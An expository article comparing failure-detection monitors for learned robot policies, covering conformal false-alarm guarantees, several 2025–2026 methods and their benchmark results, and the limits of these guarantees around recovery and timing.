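An alarm that sounds at random can satisfy either guarantee. If it sounds in 5 per cent of runs, it satisfies the first, with 40 false alarms and 190 missed failures. If it sounds in 95 per cent of runs, it satisfies the second, with 760 false alarms and 10 missed failures. The limit on false alarms also doesn't determine what share of alarms are real. With 40 false alarms, 79 per cent of alarms are real if the monitor detects 150 failures, but only 33 per cent if it detects 20.

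A designer with recordings of both successful and failed runs can compute both thresholds. If the threshold from failed runs is higher, a single alarm can meet both limits. Otherwise the scores of successful and failed runs overlap too much for a single alarm to meet both, but the robot could still ask a question at the lower threshold and stop at the higher one.

Failed runs are usually harder to collect, since someone has to let the robot fail. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses 25 unsafe runs, so the lowest limit it can set on the miss rate is 1/26, or about 4 per cent. In tests with a quadcopter, adding safe runs to the data reduced false alarms, and the limit on misses still held.

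### Unfamiliar scenes, internal features and progress

Most monitors for learned policies set their thresholds from successful runs, so how well they detect failures depends on the score. FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues, scores how unfamiliar an observation is. A network learns from successful demonstrations to turn observations into random noise centred on zero. The score is the squared distance from zero, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations.

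They tested this and several other scores on policies for four simulated tasks and for a two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. The best score in each setting averaged about 76 per cent balanced accuracy in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. A user who had to choose one score in advance would do somewhat worse. An earlier method, STAC, samples 256 action plans at every step and checks whether they agree with the previous ones. It took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 for the unfamiliarity score.

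SAFE, a 2025 system that later work uses as a baseline, reads the internal activations of a vision-language-action model. According to Park and colleagues, a small network trained on both successful and failed runs turns these activations into a failure score. The SAFE-MLP version adds up its outputs over the run, and the SAFE-LSTM version uses a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier moments.

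*Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also reads the activations but needs only successful runs. It fits a linear formula that estimates what share of the task remains. The score is this estimate minus the share that should remain, 1 − t/μ, where t is the time elapsed and μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs average 20 seconds, half the task should remain after 10. An estimate of 0.8 at that point gives a score of 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule.

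They compared these monitors on six simulated tasks with the vision-language-action model π0.5, using 300 successful and 300 failed test runs. Separation in the table measures how well the scores distinguish failed from successful runs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection figures are for monitors set to allow 5 per cent false alarms.

| Monitor | Trained on failures | Separation, all tasks | Separation, unseen tasks | Failures detected by halfway | Failures detected by the end |
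|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | no | 0.90 | 0.63 | – | – |
| SAFE-MLP | yes | 0.93 | 0.90 | 8% | 77% |
| SAFE-LSTM | yes | 0.92 | 0.86 | 37% | 72% |
| Progress Probes | no | 0.91 | 0.90 | 19% | 64% |

Progress Probes separated failed runs from successful ones nearly as well as SAFE, without training on any failed runs. But they missed 36 per cent of failures, which would be 72 of the 200 in the earlier example. On average, the alarms for detected failures came 60 per cent of the way through the run, compared with 53 per cent for SAFE-LSTM and 75 per cent for SAFE-MLP.

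The hardware results are less clear and don't settle which score works better on a real robot. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a robot arm 20 times on each of six tasks and measured how well each score separated good moments from bad ones. Progress Probes scored 0.87 for stacking blocks but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where spills can be small in the image. The paper reports averages of 0.78 for Progress Probes and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, but its figures for the six tasks average 0.72 and 0.76, which reverses the ranking.

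### Finding the moment of failure with few labels

Recorded runs normally have one label, success or failure. SAFE applies that label to every moment of the run. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the detector is trained to treat the good grasp as a failure too. Marking the moment when each run went wrong would avoid this, but someone would have to go through every recording.

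Park and colleagues' method, Hide-and-Seek, needs only a success or failure label for each run. The first part of its training pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in each successful run. The second part finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

To check the timing, they had GPT-5.2 mark the start of each failure on video, and four researchers agreed with its marks in 91 per cent of ratings. The sharpest rise came close to these marks. For OpenVLA, it came on average 42 per cent of the way through the run, and the marked start of failure at 40 per cent. The next figures are for LIBERO-10 tasks left out of the detector's training. LIBERO-10 is a set of ten long simulated tasks.

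| Policy | Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm, relative to the marked failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | SAFE-MLP | 78% | 27% of the run late |
| OpenVLA | Hide-and-Seek | 83% | 2% early |
| π0 | SAFE-MLP | 80% | 5% late |
| π0 | Hide-and-Seek | 89% | 5% early |

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) instead use a few detailed labels. They first train a detector without human labels, using two signs of trouble in the planned actions: disagreement between consecutive plans and movements of unusual size. They then mark the start of the failure in the 15 per cent of runs on which this detector is least certain.

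On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, FailureSpot separated good moments from bad ones with a score of 0.91 for π0, compared with 0.77 for the better version of SAFE. For a variant of π0, the scores were 0.86 and 0.82. FailureSpot had no advantage for OpenVLA, scoring 0.67 against 0.68, and was close to guessing when separating whole runs. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because OpenVLA plans one action at a time, so consecutive plans have no overlapping actions to compare.

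The human labels contributed most of the accuracy. With the action signals alone, the score for π0 was 0.31, worse than guessing. Labelling randomly chosen runs raised it to 0.78, and labelling the least certain runs raised it to 0.91.

### When the limit on false alarms fails

**Unseen tasks.** Park and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability holds only approximately on unseen tasks. In their simulations, scores on successful runs looked similar on familiar and unseen tasks. The results were worse on real robots. When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel in advance or replaced it with one of a new colour, the old thresholds sometimes marked almost every run as a failure, including the successful ones, which were often slow or jerky. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new setting worked better, but the robot first has to complete those runs without a working monitor.

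A robot that drops a mug, picks it up again and finishes the task counts as successful. Suppose 10 per cent of successful runs include such a slip, and these runs have the highest scores. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent of successful runs (ε = 0.05), the threshold has to lie above the scores of about half the runs with slips. If slips that ruin the task look the same at first, about half of those will also go undetected, at least until the robot gets stuck. Ma and colleagues label the moments between a slip and the recovery as failures, even in successful runs. An alarm during a slip is then correct by their moment-by-moment measure, but it still counts as a false alarm under the conformal guarantee because the run succeeded.

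**Run length.** Repeating the last score of short runs doesn't invalidate the proof, because every run is treated the same way. But the threshold ends at the common length, so the designer has to decide separately how to handle longer runs. Run length also makes detection look easier than it is, because successful runs end when the task is done, while many failed runs continue to the time limit. If every failed run did so, a timer that went off once a run had lasted longer than 95 per cent of successful runs would detect every failure and have a balanced accuracy of 97.5 per cent.

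Some scores partly work like this stopwatch. SAFE-MLP's running total can only grow. In Progress Probes, the expected share remaining becomes negative once a run exceeds the average length, so the score rises even if the estimate stays the same. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) truncated the runs of each task before comparing monitors, which should limit the advantage of scores that rise with time. On three of its four sets of simulated tasks, no monitor then scored above 0.75 at separating failures from successes. The policy and features also differed from those in other tests, so truncation may not be the only reason for these results.

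Ma and colleagues tried 15 values of ε between 0.02 and 0.9, and report that alarms preceded the average start of failure at the value with the highest accuracy on the test tasks. A user has to choose ε without knowing those results, and may get later alarms or more false ones. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging results over ε values of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, but at those levels up to a quarter of successful runs may trigger an alarm. Stricter levels need more calibration data. A 5 per cent limit needs 19 runs in the second calibration group, but Park and colleagues set aside only 12 calibration runs for their real-robot tests on familiar tasks, which leaves about eight for that group.

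### Late alarms that count as correct

Balanced accuracy counts a failure as detected if an alarm sounds at any time before the run ends. Suppose a robot moving several mugs drops one 8 seconds into a 60-second run. Alarms at 9 and 58 seconds would both count as correct, though only the first could save the remaining mugs. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, STAC had the best accuracy in 4 of 16 comparisons, but its alarms mostly came after a successful run would have finished.

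Time-weighted accuracy reduces the credit for a detected failure to 1 − t/T, where t is the time of the alarm and T is the length of the run. The alarm at 9 seconds scores 0.85 and the one at 58 seconds scores 0.03. But an alarm at 1 second, before anything has gone wrong, would score 0.98. Comparing each alarm with the marked start of the failure avoids this problem, but averaging the differences can hide large errors because an alarm 20 seconds early and one 20 seconds late cancel out.

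A designer could include timeliness in the guarantee by calibrating on the highest monitor score that each failed run reaches up to the last moment when stopping would still help. At most a fraction ε of new failures would then pass that moment without an alarm. Someone would have to mark that moment in each calibration run, but 19 marked failures would be enough for ε = 0.05.

### After the alarm

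After an alarm, the robot can try again, choose another action or wait for a person. SentryVLA's monitor measures how far the policy's internal state is from those in successful runs and pauses the robot if the distance is too large. Otherwise, the policy proposes ten candidate actions, and the robot executes the one that a second network rates as closest to what a human expert would do.

Lyu and colleagues tested the monitor on 600 simulated runs with π0. It flagged only 3 of 341 successful runs but missed 103 of 259 failures. Their criterion for choosing its threshold weighted false alarms twice as heavily as detections. The monitor has no conformal guarantee. In a hardware test, they placed an object beyond the robot's reach. Without the monitor, the arm's built-in protection stopped it in all 20 trials. With the monitor, the robot paused before this protection triggered in 16 trials,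 which protected the arm but could not complete the task.

Choosing whichever of ten candidate actions had the lowest predicted distance from the expert action raised the success rate in simulation from 56 to 73 per cent, while choosing at random gave 57. On two real tasks, success rose from 46 to 68 per cent and from 43 to 67. Conformal prediction contributed nothing to these gains, because it adds the same constant to every predicted distance and so doesn't change the ranking. The resulting bound holds with 90 per cent probability for one randomly sampled candidate. Lyu and colleagues state that this guarantee covers neither the selected action nor a whole run. The selected action is excluded because choosing the lowest prediction favours actions whose distance the network underestimates.

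None of these monitors' guarantees covers recovery after an alarm. The limit on false alarms applies to a successful run up to its first alarm, and calibration runs contain no pauses or second attempts. A robot that tries again may start with the mug on its side, a scene absent from the calibration data. The threshold also depends on elapsed time, which no longer matches the robot's progress through the task. Twenty seconds into the run, the monitor may apply the threshold for placing the mug while the robot is reaching for it again.

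The benefit to the user depends on rates that the conformal limit does not cover. Suppose that in the 1,000 runs the monitor detects 150 of the 200 failures and recovery works in 60 per cent of those, which saves 90 runs. If 40 false alarms interrupt good runs and a tenth of the interruptions spoil the task, 4 successful runs are lost. Successes rise from 800 to 886. With a recovery rate of 10 per cent, they would rise only to 811. To bound the overall success rate, the designer has to test complete runs with the monitor and the recovery procedure on, and repeat the tests after changing either.
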